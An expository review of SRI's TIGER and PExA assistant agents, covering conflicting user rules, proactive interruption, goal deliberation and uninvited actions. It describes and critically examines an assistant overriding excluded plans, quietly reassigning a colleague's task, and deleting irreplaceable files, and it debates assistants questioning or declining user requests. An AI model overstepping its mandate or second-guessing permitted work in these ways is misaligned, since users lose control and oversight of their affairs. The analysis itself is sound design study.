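An indirect conflict occurs when rules recommend compatible plans that cannot all succeed. For example, one rule might lead the office assistant to pay a conference fee in advance and another to buy a flexible air ticket, when the travel budget covers only one of them. Plans can also deadlock, with each waiting for the other to finish. Myers and Morley's methods cover only direct and situated conflicts, because indirect conflicts are hard to predict and can arise in any system that runs several activities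 at once.

### Ranking the plans

To resolve direct conflicts, Myers and Morley replace the filter with a ranking. Each strategy preference has a weight. The agent scores a plan *p* by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies and subtracting the weights of the rules it violates:

GRanking(p) = Σ GPriority(q) for q in Q⁺ₚ − Σ GPriority(q) for q in Q⁻ₚ

Q⁺ₚ is the set of rules that the plan satisfies, Q⁻ₚ is the set it violates, and GPriority(q) is the weight of rule *q*. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score and in effect drops, for that decision only, the rules that the plan violates. Those rules count again in the next ranking.

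Punishing violations does not affect which plan scores highest, although Myers and Morley describe the formula as rewarding satisfaction and punishing violation. Let W be the total weight of all the rules and S the weight of those a plan satisfies. A plan that violates the rest scores S − (W − S), or 2S − W. W is the same for every plan, so the plan with the largest S always scores highest. Rules whose contexts do not match make no difference either, because every plan satisfies them trivially.

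When weights are added up, several minor rules can outweigh a major one. Suppose the emergency rule has a weight of 5, and rules about saving fuel, staying near headquarters and finishing surveys have a weight of 2 each. If responding to a crash would violate all three minor rules, responding scores 5 − 6 = −1 and ignoring the crash scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the truck ignores it. The 2001 version of TIGER settled direct conflicts by ordering the rules. If a higher rule always beats a lower one, minor rules cannot combine to outweigh a major one, but a single rule at the top can override any number of reasonable rules below it.

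The ranking also weakens prohibitions, because the agent may use a plan that the user has excluded if the alternatives score worse, whereas the filter always rules that plan out. A user who wants a firm limit would do better with a permission requirement, which the agent checks after it has ranked its plans.

### Changing what the agent is doing

A ranking alone does not help the busy truck in Myers and Morley's example. If Ignore-Response is the only applicable plan, it has the highest score by default. The agent needs more options, so Myers and Morley have it build what they call proactive plans. These first remove whatever is blocking the plan the user wants and then carry that plan out. The method works as follows:

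1. The agent looks for a plan that fits the goal but has a precondition that does not hold. For the busy truck, this is Immediate-Response, which needs an available vehicle.
2. It looks for a resolution plan, which is a recipe for making the missing precondition true. TIGER has two that free the vehicle. Resolve-by-Delay pauses the current task and records it as pending, while Resolve-by-Termination ends the task for good.
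3. It joins the two plans, with the steps of the resolution plan first. The combined plan has the features of both.
4. It checks whether the interruption is worth the cost and discards any combined plan that fails the check.
5. It ranks the remaining combined plans together with the ordinary applicable plans and chooses the one with the highest score.

Suppose the truck is surveying a bridge when the bus crashes. The user has a rule for adopting large medical emergencies (weight 5), a rule against delaying the response to them (weight 3) and a rule against dropping surveys (weight 2). The weights are invented, but the plans and features come from TIGER.

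| Plan | Adopt the emergency (5) | Do not delay it (3) | Do not drop the survey (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the survey and respond | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | 10 |
| End the survey and respond | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | 6 |
| Respond after the survey | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied | 4 |
| Ignore the emergency | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied | 0 |

The truck pauses the survey, goes to the crash, and returns to the bridge later. If the user had written only the emergency rule, the first three plans would have tied at 5, and the ranking would not have favored going to the crash before finishing the survey. Proactive plans make a prompt response possible, but the user still has to state a preference for one.

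Myers and Morley reject the simpler design of making freeing the vehicle a subgoal of Immediate-Response, because the agent would then choose between pausing and ending the survey only after it had chosen Immediate-Response. Combining the plans before the agent chooses one lets the user's guidance apply to the whole course of action. The developers could have written the combined plans themselves for a library this small, but in a larger one they would have had to write the same recovery steps many times.

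#### Deciding whether to interrupt

TIGER considers a proactive plan, which would interrupt a truck's current task, only under three conditions. The current task must not be nearly complete, which the agent judges from the expected time remaining. The new task must have at least as high a priority as the current one. At least one of the user's strategy preferences must also apply and match the proactive plan.

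Because the priority condition requires only equal priority, a truck on its way to one medical emergency may leave it for another that is no more urgent. The condition on remaining time stops a truck from leaving only if it has nearly finished helping the people at the first emergency.

Myers and Morley considered more general ways to make this decision. A formula could weigh every factor automatically, but it would have to compare things that have no common measure, such as the cost of stopping a task and the importance of a new one. Asking the user each time would be flexible but could mean many questions. They planned instead to use policies, such as allowing an interruption only if the new task has a higher priority and the cost of recovery is below a set limit. The agent would ask the user about any case the policies did not settle.

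Stopping a task halfway can also cause problems. If a truck has already picked up supplies for a town, it should at least drop them at a depot so that another vehicle can deliver them. Some software handles interruptions by returning to a saved state, but a truck cannot undo its journey. It needs a recovery procedure that leads from its current state to a safe one, and in the worst case every combination of circumstances needs a different procedure.

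SRI wrote TIGER's recovery procedures by hand, which was manageable because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks did not affect one another. Recovery is more complicated in office work. An assistant that stops arranging a client's visit may have to release rooms, withdraw invitations and tell colleagues to stop preparing presentations, and the right steps depend on how much it has already done.

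### Advice that a planner can set aside

SRI had already studied conflicting instructions in its work on planners. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers 2000) compares two methods. In soft enforcement, the planner prefers choices that fit the user's advice but ignores any advice that introduces a conflict. This method finds a plan quickly, though often not the best one. In local maxima search, the planner looks through subsets of the advice for one it can satisfy completely, and it finds better subsets the longer it runs.

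For example, suppose a relief team has one helicopter with fuel for a single long flight or two short ones, and the user has asked the planner to use it for one distant survey and two nearby ones. A planner using soft enforcement might consider the distant survey first, assign the helicopter to it, and then disregard the other two requests. A planner using local maxima search could try the two nearby surveys together and satisfy two requests instead of one.

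The ranking in TIGER is closer to soft enforcement, since the agent makes one choice at a time and violates a rule when other rules outweigh it. The agent could not easily use local maxima search, because it has no complete plan to test a subset of the rules against, and an emergency leaves little time for searching. A working agent may therefore satisfy fewer of a user's instructions than a planner given the same ones.

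Later planning research treats preferences similarly. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) describes soft goals, which a plan need not achieve but gains value from achieving. A plan's utility is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the plan's cost. TIGER's score has no term for cost. The cost of an interruption matters only in the earlier check, so two proactive plans that pass it can score the same even if their interruptions differ in cost.

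#### When ignoring advice helps

Robot soccer provides some evidence about whether an agent should be free to disregard advice. In *Integration of Advice in an Action-Selection Architecture*, Carpenter, Riley and colleagues (2003) built a simulated team that took advice from a coach, which was also a program. The team handled some conflicts by a method very similar to soft enforcement. A player with the ball worked down a list of options. If it had at least an 80% chance of scoring, it shot, even if the coach had recommended a pass. If the chance was lower, it considered the coach's pass first.

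The researchers ran thirty games under each condition against the same opponent. The team did better with each of the three coaches tested than with none. When the players strictly followed all of their own coach's advice, they did slightly but significantly worse than when they could ignore some of it. With random advice, the team did much worse than with no coach.

These results support letting an agent override advice about how to reach an agreed goal. In soccer, the coach and the player both want to score, so a coach who recommends a pass would presumably be happy if the player scored instead. But a user who asks her assistant not to move meetings with Bill may have no further goal against which the assistant can check her instruction. If the assistant moves one of those meetings to make her calendar neater, it has not done what she asked.

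Myers and Morley's weights let the user indicate how much each preference matters, but the agent can still violate one without her knowing. In their 2002 method, the agent does not tell her which rules it overrode or ask her to choose, although they expected interactive methods to be important in a complete system. In a thesis on planning, Eifler tested explanations of conflicts between goals and found that users who had them were better at identifying the trade-offs. Some explanations describe how little a constraint would have to be relaxed to remove the conflict. In the bus crash, the truck could tell the user that it can respond at once if it may leave the survey for two hours.

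### Conflicts that weights cannot settle

Researchers still dispute that designers can remove conflicts in advance. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) divides conflicts into three broad groups. In the first, constraints contradict each other or appeal to values with no common measure. In the second, the constraints are consistent, but the available actions cannot satisfy them all, as when two tasks need the same vehicle. In the third, the agent lacks the information to tell what would comply. SRI's direct conflicts belong to the first group, and its example of the busy truck belongs to the second. Myers and Morley have no category for the third.

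Jones and colleagues think designers can often deal with contradictory constraints when introducing them. They concentrate on conflicts that depend on the situation, because nobody can foresee every way rules will interact with an open-ended world. In one of their simulated cases, an autonomous ship must protect merchant vessels from pirates, who attack four vessels at once when the ship can reach only one in time.

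Four instances of the same duty conflict here, so ranking one duty above another doesn't help. TIGER's weights have the same limitation. If one crash has injured six people and another sixty, the rule about emergencies with more than five people supports responding to either one equally. The user could add a rule for larger emergencies, but the problem would return with two crashes of similar size. In 1,000 simulated attacks, the ship avoided the most ransom when it considered both a vessel's value and its own chance of reaching that vessel in time. Choosing the nearest or most valuable vessel worked less well.

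This kind of calculation can also go wrong. In another case, a sailor has fallen overboard and the ship is running short of fuel. A policy that only compares the value of a rescue with that of returning to port will sometimes turn the ship around after the sailor has been spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. Jones and colleagues found that a policy of never abandoning a sailor once spotted performed almost as well overall. SRI's language could express that exception by putting "the sailor is in sight" in the agent context and giving the rule a very high weight, but only if someone had anticipated the case.

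The closest parallel to proactive plans is a case in which the ship finds an object adrift just as pirates threaten a vessel. The ship sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, goes after the pirates, and inspects the object later. As with the paused survey, the agent changes the situation so that it can do both tasks. TIGER could do this only with resolution plans its developers had written for the purpose. Jones and colleagues want an agent to notice that a drone normally used for tracking lifeboats would also work here.

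They do not provide a system that can do this for the full range of conflicts they describe, and they found no earlier work that met all their requirements. They relied on examples where they thought the acceptable answer was clear, and did not study what people would choose. Their examples are better evidence of the shortcomings of fixed priorities than of how well an agent could manage without them.

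### Whether autonomy rules can conflict

Myers and Morley confine their methods to strategy preferences because they believe that rules for adjustable autonomy cannot conflict. This is true of the rules they defined. An agent can obey any number of permission requirements by asking the user and not acting if the user refuses. Consultation requirements don't conflict either, because two rules about the same variable require the agent to refer the same choice to the same person.

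A rule that limits when the assistant may ask for permission does not contradict a rule that requires permission. Suppose the user tells the office assistant not to contact her during client meetings, and a colleague then asks for a meeting at 5:30 while she is with a client. The five o'clock rule requires her permission, so the assistant can obey both rules by waiting to ask until the client meeting ends. If the colleague needs an answer within ten minutes, the user may lose the meeting. Autonomy rules are consistent because the assistant can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, just as the busy truck could follow its instructions by doing nothing and so help no one.

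An autonomy rule can conflict with a strategy preference. The user may have told a truck to respond to large emergencies and also to ask before abandoning a survey. If she refuses permission and the truck's only other plan is to ignore the emergency, the truck violates the strategy preference. Her refusal overrides her earlier preference because the truck checks for permission after ranking its plans. This is reasonable if she understood what she was refusing.

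The claim fails once a rule can also give the agent freedom to act. SRI later took up this kind of advice for assistants that act without being asked. Suppose the user keeps the five o'clock rule and adds the rule "Schedule project reviews without asking me." If the only time for a review is 5:30, the first rule requires the assistant to ask and the second forbids it.

She could have meant only that the assistant need not ask about reviews. It could then still ask about reviews after five without breaking either rule, but her new rule would change nothing for those reviews. The permissive default already lets the assistant schedule earlier reviews without asking. The new rule therefore has an effect only if it sometimes overrides the five o'clock rule, and the assistant needs a way to tell when.

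Carpenter and colleagues list four criteria from earlier work for choosing between conflicting pieces of advice: prefer the one that is more specific, more recent, from a higher authority, or more likely to succeed. Specificity does not help here, because one rule is limited to project reviews and the other to evenings, and neither is a special case of the other. Authority does not help either, because both rules come from the same user. Nor does likelihood of success, since the assistant could schedule the meeting whether or not she wanted it. That leaves recency, which favours the new rule, although she may have forgotten the five o'clock rule when she wrote it.

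If the assistant is still unsure, it can ask the user, since an unwanted question bothers her less than losing an evening without her agreement. Asking would be a poor fallback for a truck that may respond to emergencies alone but must not leave a survey without asking, when nobody is answering the radio.

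## Delegated office tasks and requests the assistant questions

PExA kept TIGER's combination of a plan library and user advice, but the library now covered client visits, meetings, expense claims and messages to colleagues.

Tasks in TIGER came from emergencies and several officials and competed for vehicles, whereas most office tasks come from the user and compete for her money and time. An overloaded truck can ignore a task, but an assistant that silently ignored its user's requests would be useless. PExA therefore had to tell her when a request caused a problem, which meant working out in advance what its plans would involve.

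### The delegative model

PExA's developers called their approach delegative. The user decides what needs doing and which tasks she is comfortable giving to the assistant. PExA then works much as a well-trained human assistant would, fairly independently but within the limits she sets. It asks her for information and confirms important decisions with her.

They chose this approach because they thought a busy office worker usually has the skills her job requires but has too much to do. Someone with a failing memory instead needs a system that watches what she does and steps in when she makes a mistake.

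PExA acts as a delegate. It takes on a whole job, such as drawing up an agenda, and returns with the agenda or a problem, so the user can do something else in the meantime. A collaborator would share the task with the user. The software might propose a time for lunch, the user might move it, and the software would then adjust the next talk, so each would have to follow what the other was doing.

The difference is less sharp when a job goes badly. In a use case that PExA's developers wrote, a user called Helen asks for help with a sponsor's visit, and PExA cannot fit everything into the day. It offers three agendas, each relaxing some requirement, and she rejects them all. It then suggests ways to simplify the problem. She drops a demonstration and has one colleague replace another, and PExA produces new agendas for her to choose from. For a while the two work on the same problem, although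 Helen joins in only when PExA gets stuck.

The user also loses track more easily when she and the assistant work separately. She may forget what she has handed over, or not realise how much of her budget an earlier task will use.

### Two classes of advice

PExA's advice fell into two classes, one about the strategy for a task and the other about the assistant's autonomy. Its developers gave these examples:

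| Advice | Class | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid rescheduling meetings with Bill" | Strategy | Discourages one way of resolving a clash in the calendar |
| "Get approval for purchases from Ray or Tom" | Strategy | Limits who can act as approver |
| "Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00" | Autonomy | Requires the user's approval |
| "Let me choose airline flights" | Autonomy | Leaves the value of a variable to the user |
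| "Consult me when deciding how to respond to requests to cancel staff meetings" | Autonomy | Leaves the choice of plan to the user |

The rule about purchases specifies how the assistant should fill in a variable in its purchasing plan. It resembles a permission requirement, but it concerns Ray's and Tom's approval, not the user's. If the user wants to approve purchases too, she needs a separate rule.

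Unlike the formal consultation requirement in the relief work, the last example lets the user choose between plans. The rule about flights is narrower because it lets her pick the flight, but the assistant can still decide that she will fly rather than take the train.

### Goal advice and execution advice

Both classes mainly concern tasks the assistant has already taken on. The user chose PExA's tasks by handing them over one at a time. Myers and Yorke-Smith also wanted the user to be able to give standing advice on how the assistant managed its tasks. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith distinguish two kinds of such advice in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*. Goal advice limits which tasks the agent takes on, as in "Attend only one conference this summer." Execution advice limits how it carries them out, as in "Fly on a US carrier."

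Suppose the user is already registered for one summer conference and asks the assistant to register her for another. The goal advice counts against accepting the request. The execution advice applies only once the assistant has accepted it and starts looking for flights.

Goal advice often concerns a combination of tasks. Another example in the paper is "Don't invite multiple candidates on the same day." The assistant may invite either Alice or Bob for Monday, but not both. It therefore has to compare a new request with every task it has already accepted.

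The two kinds of advice can interact. If no US carrier flies to the conference city, the advice about airlines becomes a reason not to go. An assistant that considered execution advice only when booking flights might already have paid the registration fee.

In Thangarajah and colleagues' model, advice is soft, so the agent can consider options that go against it but counts the conflict as a disadvantage. This seems right when the user herself asks for a second conference, since she may have changed her mind. It seems less suitable for tasks that PExA could receive from other people's assistants, because a user who limits her travel would probably not want those tasks to override the limit.

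### Candidate and adopted goals

Thangarajah and colleagues observe that most BDI systems adopt every goal they receive and deal with conflicts only when they arise. Their model separates candidate goals from adopted goals. A candidate goal is a task that someone wants done, whether or not it is possible. "Interview Alice at nine on Monday" and "Interview Bob at nine on Monday" can both be candidate goals. An adopted goal is one the agent has accepted, and it must be compatible with the agent's other adopted goals. It becomes an intention once the agent commits to a way of achieving it, such as e-mailing Alice three possible dates.

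The agent can therefore keep a request as a candidate goal, instead of obeying or rejecting it, and return to it if circumstances change.

The adopted goals, taken together, have to meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A request that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The goals do not contradict one another | Interview Bob at nine on Monday, when the agent has already agreed to arrange Alice's interview for that time |
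| Coherence | The goals are consistent with one another, given the agent's beliefs | Register for a conference that the agent believes has already finished |
| Feasibility | The agent can achieve all the goals with its available plans and alongside its current intentions | Attend a conference when a laptop purchase will use up the money |
| Reasonableness | The goals make sense together, given the agent's beliefs and intentions | Buy a laptop the day after ordering one |

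The first two conditions are common in BDI research. Even these depend on background knowledge, since the agent can detect that the two interviews clash only if it knows that the interviewer cannot hold both at once.

Judging whether a request is reasonable requires much more knowledge of the user's world. Thangarajah and colleagues imagine a user who asks her assistant to buy a laptop, forgets, and asks again the next day. The requests do not contradict each other, and the assistant can carry out both if she has enough money. But an office worker rarely buys a computer, so the assistant should check whether she wants a second one. If she worked in procurement, the same request might be ordinary.

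The assistant cannot tell from the request alone whether she has forgotten the first laptop or wants another for a new colleague, but it can find out quickly by asking her. A mistaken repeat order is harder to catch when she buys the item often, as with printer paper, because two orders in a week would not look strange. The check works best for rare purchases, which also tend to be expensive.

### Estimating what a task will cost

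To judge whether a task was feasible, PExA needed to estimate the task's resource use before starting it. Morley, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2006) describe the method, which they built into SPARK, in *Continuous Refinement of Agent Resource Estimates*. The agent calculates a lower bound, which is the least the task can use, and an upper bound, which is the most it could use if nothing goes wrong.

The agent first builds a tree of all the ways its plans could break the task into steps. It finds a cost range for each step and combines the ranges from the bottom of the tree up. If the task needs several steps, the agent adds their ranges. If there are alternative ways to do a step, it takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among them.

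In one example, the task is to arrange a group visit. Security clearance for the visitors costs $300 and publicity for a seminar costs $100. Catering costs between $20 and $1,000, depending on whether the guests have a simple lunch or the agent hires an outside caterer. The visit therefore costs between $420 and $1,400 in total.

A user with $300 cannot afford the visit, one with $1,500 can afford it whatever happens, and for one with $800 it depends on the price of lunch. Morley and colleagues wanted agents to make conservative commitments that ruled out running short. An assistant that followed this rule strictly would question the visit at $800, even though a cheap lunch would keep the user well within budget.

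The agent can avoid some unnecessary questions by narrowing its estimates as it learns more. If it does not know how many people are coming, it estimates that an outside caterer will cost between $120 and $1,000. If it knows that thirty people are coming, the estimate is $300 to $600, at $10 to $20 a head. The agent also updates its estimates at the end of the observation phase in each cycle and drops alternatives that are no longer possible.

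These bounds hold only if the developers have described every step that uses money and no step fails. Morley and colleagues expected the agent to keep a reserve for small problems, such as a flight that costs more than planned, and to reconsider after a large one. They left the handling of income to future research, so the method counts what a task will spend but not money that may arrive in the meantime.

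### When a request does not fit

In Thangarajah and colleagues' model, an agent that receives an infeasible request can reject it, postpone it, suspend or change an existing goal, or take on a further goal that makes the new one possible. They think an agent that always rejects such requests gives too much weight to its existing goals, since the new goal may matter more. TIGER's proactive plans, which freed a busy truck for an emergency, reflected similar reasoning.

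In one example, a user has $850 available. Her assistant has nearly finished buying her a laptop and has started arranging her trip to CP, a conference on constraint programming. She now asks to attend AAMAS, a conference on software agents, and gives this request a high priority. She has also told the assistant never to drop an intention.

The model treats the choice as a constraint optimisation problem, the "COP" of the paper's title. The agent scores each possible change to its goals by the importance of the goals it includes and how well it respects her advice, then picks the best. In this case, the agent shortens the CP trip to just the main conference and applies for a departmental travel grant. If the grant is approved, the agent can adopt the goal of attending AAMAS.

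The user might be surprised that she is no longer going to the CP workshops. Her rule protected the trip as a whole but not its parts, so the assistant could shorten the trip without breaking the rule. The assistant also accepted a cancellation penalty, because its simple scoring method ignored the cost of changing plans. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that an assistant might consult the user when no option is clearly best, but here one option scored highest.

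Thangarajah and colleagues left open whether an agent could solve such problems quickly enough in practice. In PExA's more cautious approach, the assistant pointed out the problem, recommended ways around it, and worked with the user on the one she chose.

### Whether questioning a request protects control

The case for questioning requests is that a user's control over the assistant depends on knowing what she is asking for. If she forgets that she has already requested a laptop and requests another, an assistant that follows her words will buy a computer she doesn't want. A question lets her correct the mistake before the assistant spends the money. If she makes two requests that cannot both succeed, the assistant has to ask her which to carry out or choose for her.

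In the delegative model, the user decides what needs doing, so an assistant that questions her decision takes back a little of that job. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat help, like delegation, as coming in levels, and a user who asked for a laptop did not ask for advice on whether to buy it. Thangarajah and colleagues also mention requests that are "not in her best interest", which goes beyond preventing slips of memory. To identify such requests, the assistant needs some idea of her interests, and she may not agree with it.

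She also did not write the rule behind the question. She can withdraw the five o'clock rule if it becomes a nuisance, but PExA's developers built in the criticism of requests. If they misjudged what was normal for her job, she could face the same pointless question every week from software intended to reduce her workload.

These objections apply mainly to reasonableness. If the user lacks the money for a trip, it is unaffordable whether or not the assistant says so. But the assistant can buy her a second laptop, and its only reason not to is its judgement that she should not want one.

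The objections are much weaker if the user can dismiss the question and have the task done. Thangarajah and colleagues want the assistant to check whether she wishes to proceed, which leaves the decision with her. If it refused to buy the laptop or demanded a justification, it would limit her control. Even a question she can dismiss may delay the task while she is away, so the assistant should ask only when a mistake would do more harm than a delay.

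### Helen's conference registration

The same use case shows how these ideas might work together. While PExA is preparing for the sponsor's visit, Helen asks it to register her for AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The scenario was written as an illustration and does not record a trial. PExA's developers did not say which rule applies at each step, but the mechanisms they described explain most of the steps.

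| Step | What PExA does | Rule or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Helen lacks the funds for the trip | Warns her | Feasibility |
| She could cancel another trip, postpone buying a laptop or apply for a travel grant | Recommends these options and leaves the choice to her | Changes to her goals that would restore feasibility |
| She chooses the grant and tells PExA to continue registering her | Acts on both instructions | Delegation |
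| The registration fee is due | Asks the company's procurement office to pay | Her earlier advice to have the company prepay if there is time |
| Procurement does not confirm the payment, and the deadline is approaching | Recommends paying with her credit card and waits for her agreement | Confirmation of an important decision |
| Helen agrees | Pays, cancels the company's payment and starts an expense claim | Her approval of the card payment, and the steps that follow from it |

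Helen has not received the grant but is confident that she will, so she overrides the first warning and PExA continues with the registration. In Thangarajah and colleagues' version of the problem, the agent waits for the grant before it adopts the new conference as a goal. Overriding the warning gets Helen registered sooner, but if the department denies the grant, she will have paid for a conference she cannot afford to attend. Morley and colleagues' estimates leave out future income, so they cannot show which approach is better. Helen probably has more information than PExA about how her department awards grants.

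PExA does not check with Helen before asking the procurement office to pay, because she has already stated her preference. This is a strategy preference, or execution advice in the other scheme. It applies only if there is enough time, and PExA judges that there is.

The request to use Helen's credit card is harder to explain, because the use case does not mention a permission requirement for card payments. The question probably comes from a point in the plan where the developers had PExA consult the user. Helen could have changed this beforehand, since PExA accepted instructions such as "Prepay with my credit card when the fee is less than $500." It might then have paid a small fee without interrupting her, but she would have lost the chance to call procurement and find out what had happened.

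That call might have been worthwhile. PExA has received no confirmation, but procurement may have paid the fee without sending one. If so, the card payment would pay for the same registration twice, much like the second laptop. PExA tries to prevent this by cancelling the company's payment, but it would be safer to cancel first and wait for confirmation before paying by card, if the deadline allowed it.

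PExA submits an expense claim that Helen did not separately request, although she would presumably want one after paying with her own card. When she asks why the money has not arrived, PExA explains that claims usually take five working days and that it submitted hers three days ago. Two days later, it warns her that the payment is late and e-mails the travel audit office without waiting for her to ask.

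## Acting without being asked

Helen never asked PExA to e-mail the travel audit office about her late reimbursement, but she had asked it to register her for the conference, so the e-mail could be seen as a late step in that task. PExA's reassignment of a task in the same use case is harder to explain this way. Sixty hours before the sponsor's visit, PExA notices that Dave is behind with his two demonstration tasks and has little free time, so it gives one of them to Alice. The use case does not mention PExA asking Helen, Dave or Alice about the change.

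An agent is proactive when it acts on its own initiative. Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007), in *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent*, wanted an assistant to anticipate its user's needs, opportunities and problems and act on them. When the user delegates a task, her request is good evidence that she wants it done, and she expects something to happen. When the agent acts uninvited, it lacks that evidence and she isn't expecting anything. She may not have noticed that anything needed doing, so she is unlikely to check whether the agent did it well.

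### From a pattern to a suggestion

Later in 2007, Myers and Yorke-Smith, in *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent*, added a metalevel layer to the BDI model that identifies actions that might help the user and determines when to perform them. Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2012), in *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management*, describe the design that SRI went on to build and first published in 2009. Its designers included Myers and Morley.

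The design uses rules called assistance patterns to generate goals that might help the user. A component called the Suggestion Manager then decides whether the agent should act, ask her, make a suggestion or do nothing.

To propose anything useful, the agent needs to know what the user is doing. *A Context-Aware Personal Desktop Assistant* (Bui, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) describes a Workflow Tracker that records the user's actions in her e-mail, web browser and office programs and compares them with stored workflows. In one workflow, reviewing a paper for a journal, the user downloads the paper and a review form, prints the paper, fills in the form and e-mails it back. The tracker estimates how likely she is to have reached each step, and which file or message the step involves. It also allows for her doing something unrelated, such as reading other e-mails.

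One assistance pattern proposes that the agent carry out the next step of a workflow. In the journal review, it would work as follows:

1. The tracker estimates that the user is reviewing a paper and has downloaded the paper and the form.
2. The pattern identifies printing as the next step. It checks that the step can start now and that the agent is able to do it.
3. It checks that none of the user's advice forbids the agent to take this step.
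4. If the step passes these checks, the pattern proposes the goal of printing the paper.
5. The Suggestion Manager decides what to do about the proposal.

The agent has not committed to anything by the fourth step. The proposal resembles a candidate goal in Thangarajah and colleagues' model, except that it comes from the agent.

The third step works well for a plain prohibition such as "Never print my documents", because the user will not receive suggestions she has ruled out. It is less clearly suited to the five o'clock rule, which only requires her permission, because she can give that by accepting a suggestion. If the pattern treats this rule as a prohibition, the assistant will never propose an evening meeting, however useful. The check should therefore block only the actions she has ruled out altogether.

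The Suggestion Manager takes into account the user's preferences about interruptions, her current activity, the cost and reversibility of the action, the agent's confidence in its information, and any permissions she has given. For example, if the tracker cannot tell which of two papers she is reviewing, the agent might suggest printing one of them rather than print it without asking. The suggestion appears in a sidebar on her screen, where she can ignore it.

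An earlier Microsoft system called LookOut chose between similar options. It read the e-mail that a user had just opened and estimated whether she would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her about her intentions, or filled in an appointment for her to edit, as Horvitz explains in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut chose by weighing expected benefits and drawbacks, whereas SRI's agent also had to respect explicit advice.

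### Nine principles

Yorke-Smith and colleagues list nine principles for proactive behaviour. Six concern the quality of the help, which should be valuable to the user, pertinent to her situation, and within the agent's competence. It should also be unobtrusive, transparent enough for her to understand, and anticipatory, meaning that it considers future needs as well as present ones. The other three principles, that the behaviour should be controllable, deferent and safe, bear most directly on her control over the agent.

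An assistant's behaviour is controllable when the user can scrutinize it and it stays within her mandate. When she delegates a task, her request supplies much of that mandate. When the assistant acts without being asked, the mandate has to come from advice she gave earlier or from her answer to a suggestion. Uninvited actions are also harder to scrutinize, because she will not ask about something she does not know has happened. If PExA does not tell Helen about Alice's new task, she may find out only when Alice gives the demonstration. Even if Helen would have approved, she will have had no chance to object that Alice was the wrong person.

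A deferent agent lets the user ignore an offer or take over a step, and it does not press her for an answer. Horvitz designed LookOut to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler", a phrase that the SRI researchers borrowed for the title of their 2009 paper. If the user did not respond to a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that she was more likely to want the service.

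An agent that defers to its user by not interrupting her can leave her with less control. If it quietly reassigns Dave's task, it doesn't interrupt Helen, but she has no say in the change. Insisting on her answer before changing anything would be less deferent but would give her more control. Helen would probably prefer the interruption when a change affects other people.

### What counts as safe

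An action is safe if the user thinks it has few bad consequences. Yorke-Smith and colleagues make this more exact with graded definitions. The strictest requires an action to leave the world unchanged. A more lenient definition allows a change if the agent can reverse it immediately and at no cost. Another requires that the action not harm other people's tasks.

These definitions give different results for four ordinary office actions:

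| Action | World unchanged? | Free and immediate reversal? | No harm to others' tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Yes | Yes, as there is nothing to reverse | Yes |
| Accepting a meeting | No | Only until the organiser relies on the answer | Usually |
| Sending an e-mail | No | No | Depends on what it contains |
| Moving a shared booking | No | Only while the old slot is free and nobody has acted on the change | Often not |

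Reading a file is safe by all three definitions, but the agent cannot unlearn what it has read. If the file lists salaries, a later suggestion based on it could reveal them to anyone who can see the user's screen.

Reversing the agent's acceptance of a meeting can become more disruptive as time passes. The agent can easily delete a tentative entry in the user's own calendar. It can still withdraw an acceptance after the organiser has received it, but by then the organiser may have booked a room or turned down another time. The agent would need to know what the organiser had done to tell whether withdrawing would cause any inconvenience.

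An e-mail fails the second test as soon as the recipient can read it, but the agent can often safely write a draft and leave the user to send it. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain agent do less, but do it correctly, to spare the user the work of undoing mistakes. When LookOut could not identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose.

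The definitions do not fall into a simple order, as moving a shared booking shows. Suppose the agent moves a project review from Tuesday to Wednesday and could easily move it back a minute later. In that minute, a colleague sees the change and accepts another appointment for Tuesday. The move looked reversible when the agent made it, but it still disrupted someone else's plans.

The test about other people's tasks would not be enough by itself either. An e-mail that reveals the user's salary to a colleague may harm nobody's task but would still bother the user. The general principle covers this case because it refers to the user's opinion of the consequences, but the agent then needs to know that opinion.

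Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had drawn a similar distinction for software agents. They imagined an agent that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Their "dont-disturb" constraint sets a condition the agent must never violate, such as not deleting a file that has no backup. The agent can obey by copying the file to tape before deleting it, so that the file can be recovered. Their "restore" constraint requires the agent only to clean up by the time it finishes, for example by recompressing a file after reading it.

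In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, a dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, but her order overrides a restore constraint. If the agent can only do what she asked by leaving a file uncompressed, it does so despite a constraint to restore the file. When the agent acts without being asked, no order justifies leaving things unrestored, so it is reasonable to hold an uninvited action to a stricter standard than a delegated one with the same effects.

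Weld and Etzioni thought that cleaning up would usually be easy for software, because most software actions have an inverse. But they assumed that the agent had complete and correct information and that nothing else changed the world while it worked. Neither assumption holds for a shared calendar, which other people can change while the agent works, as the colleague did by adding an appointment.

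### The reversed default

TIGER's relief agents could act alone unless a rule restricted them, and PExA treated delegated tasks in much the same way. Yorke-Smith and colleagues reverse this default for actions the user hasn't asked for. The agent only suggests such an action unless the user's advice allows it to act, as in "Always accept tasks delegated to me by my manager."

| User's advice | Delegated task | Uninvited action |
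|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | The agent does not do it | The pattern does not propose it |
| Does not cover the action | The agent goes ahead | The agent may suggest it |
| Allows the action | The agent goes ahead | The agent may go ahead |

One argument for the reversal is that the agent has less evidence of what the user wants when it acts unasked. A user who asks for a project review has stated her goal, even if the agent may then choose a poor time for it. Without a request, the agent has to infer her goal, and it may get both the goal and the situation wrong. If it makes a suggestion instead of acting, she can correct the inference before it has any effect.

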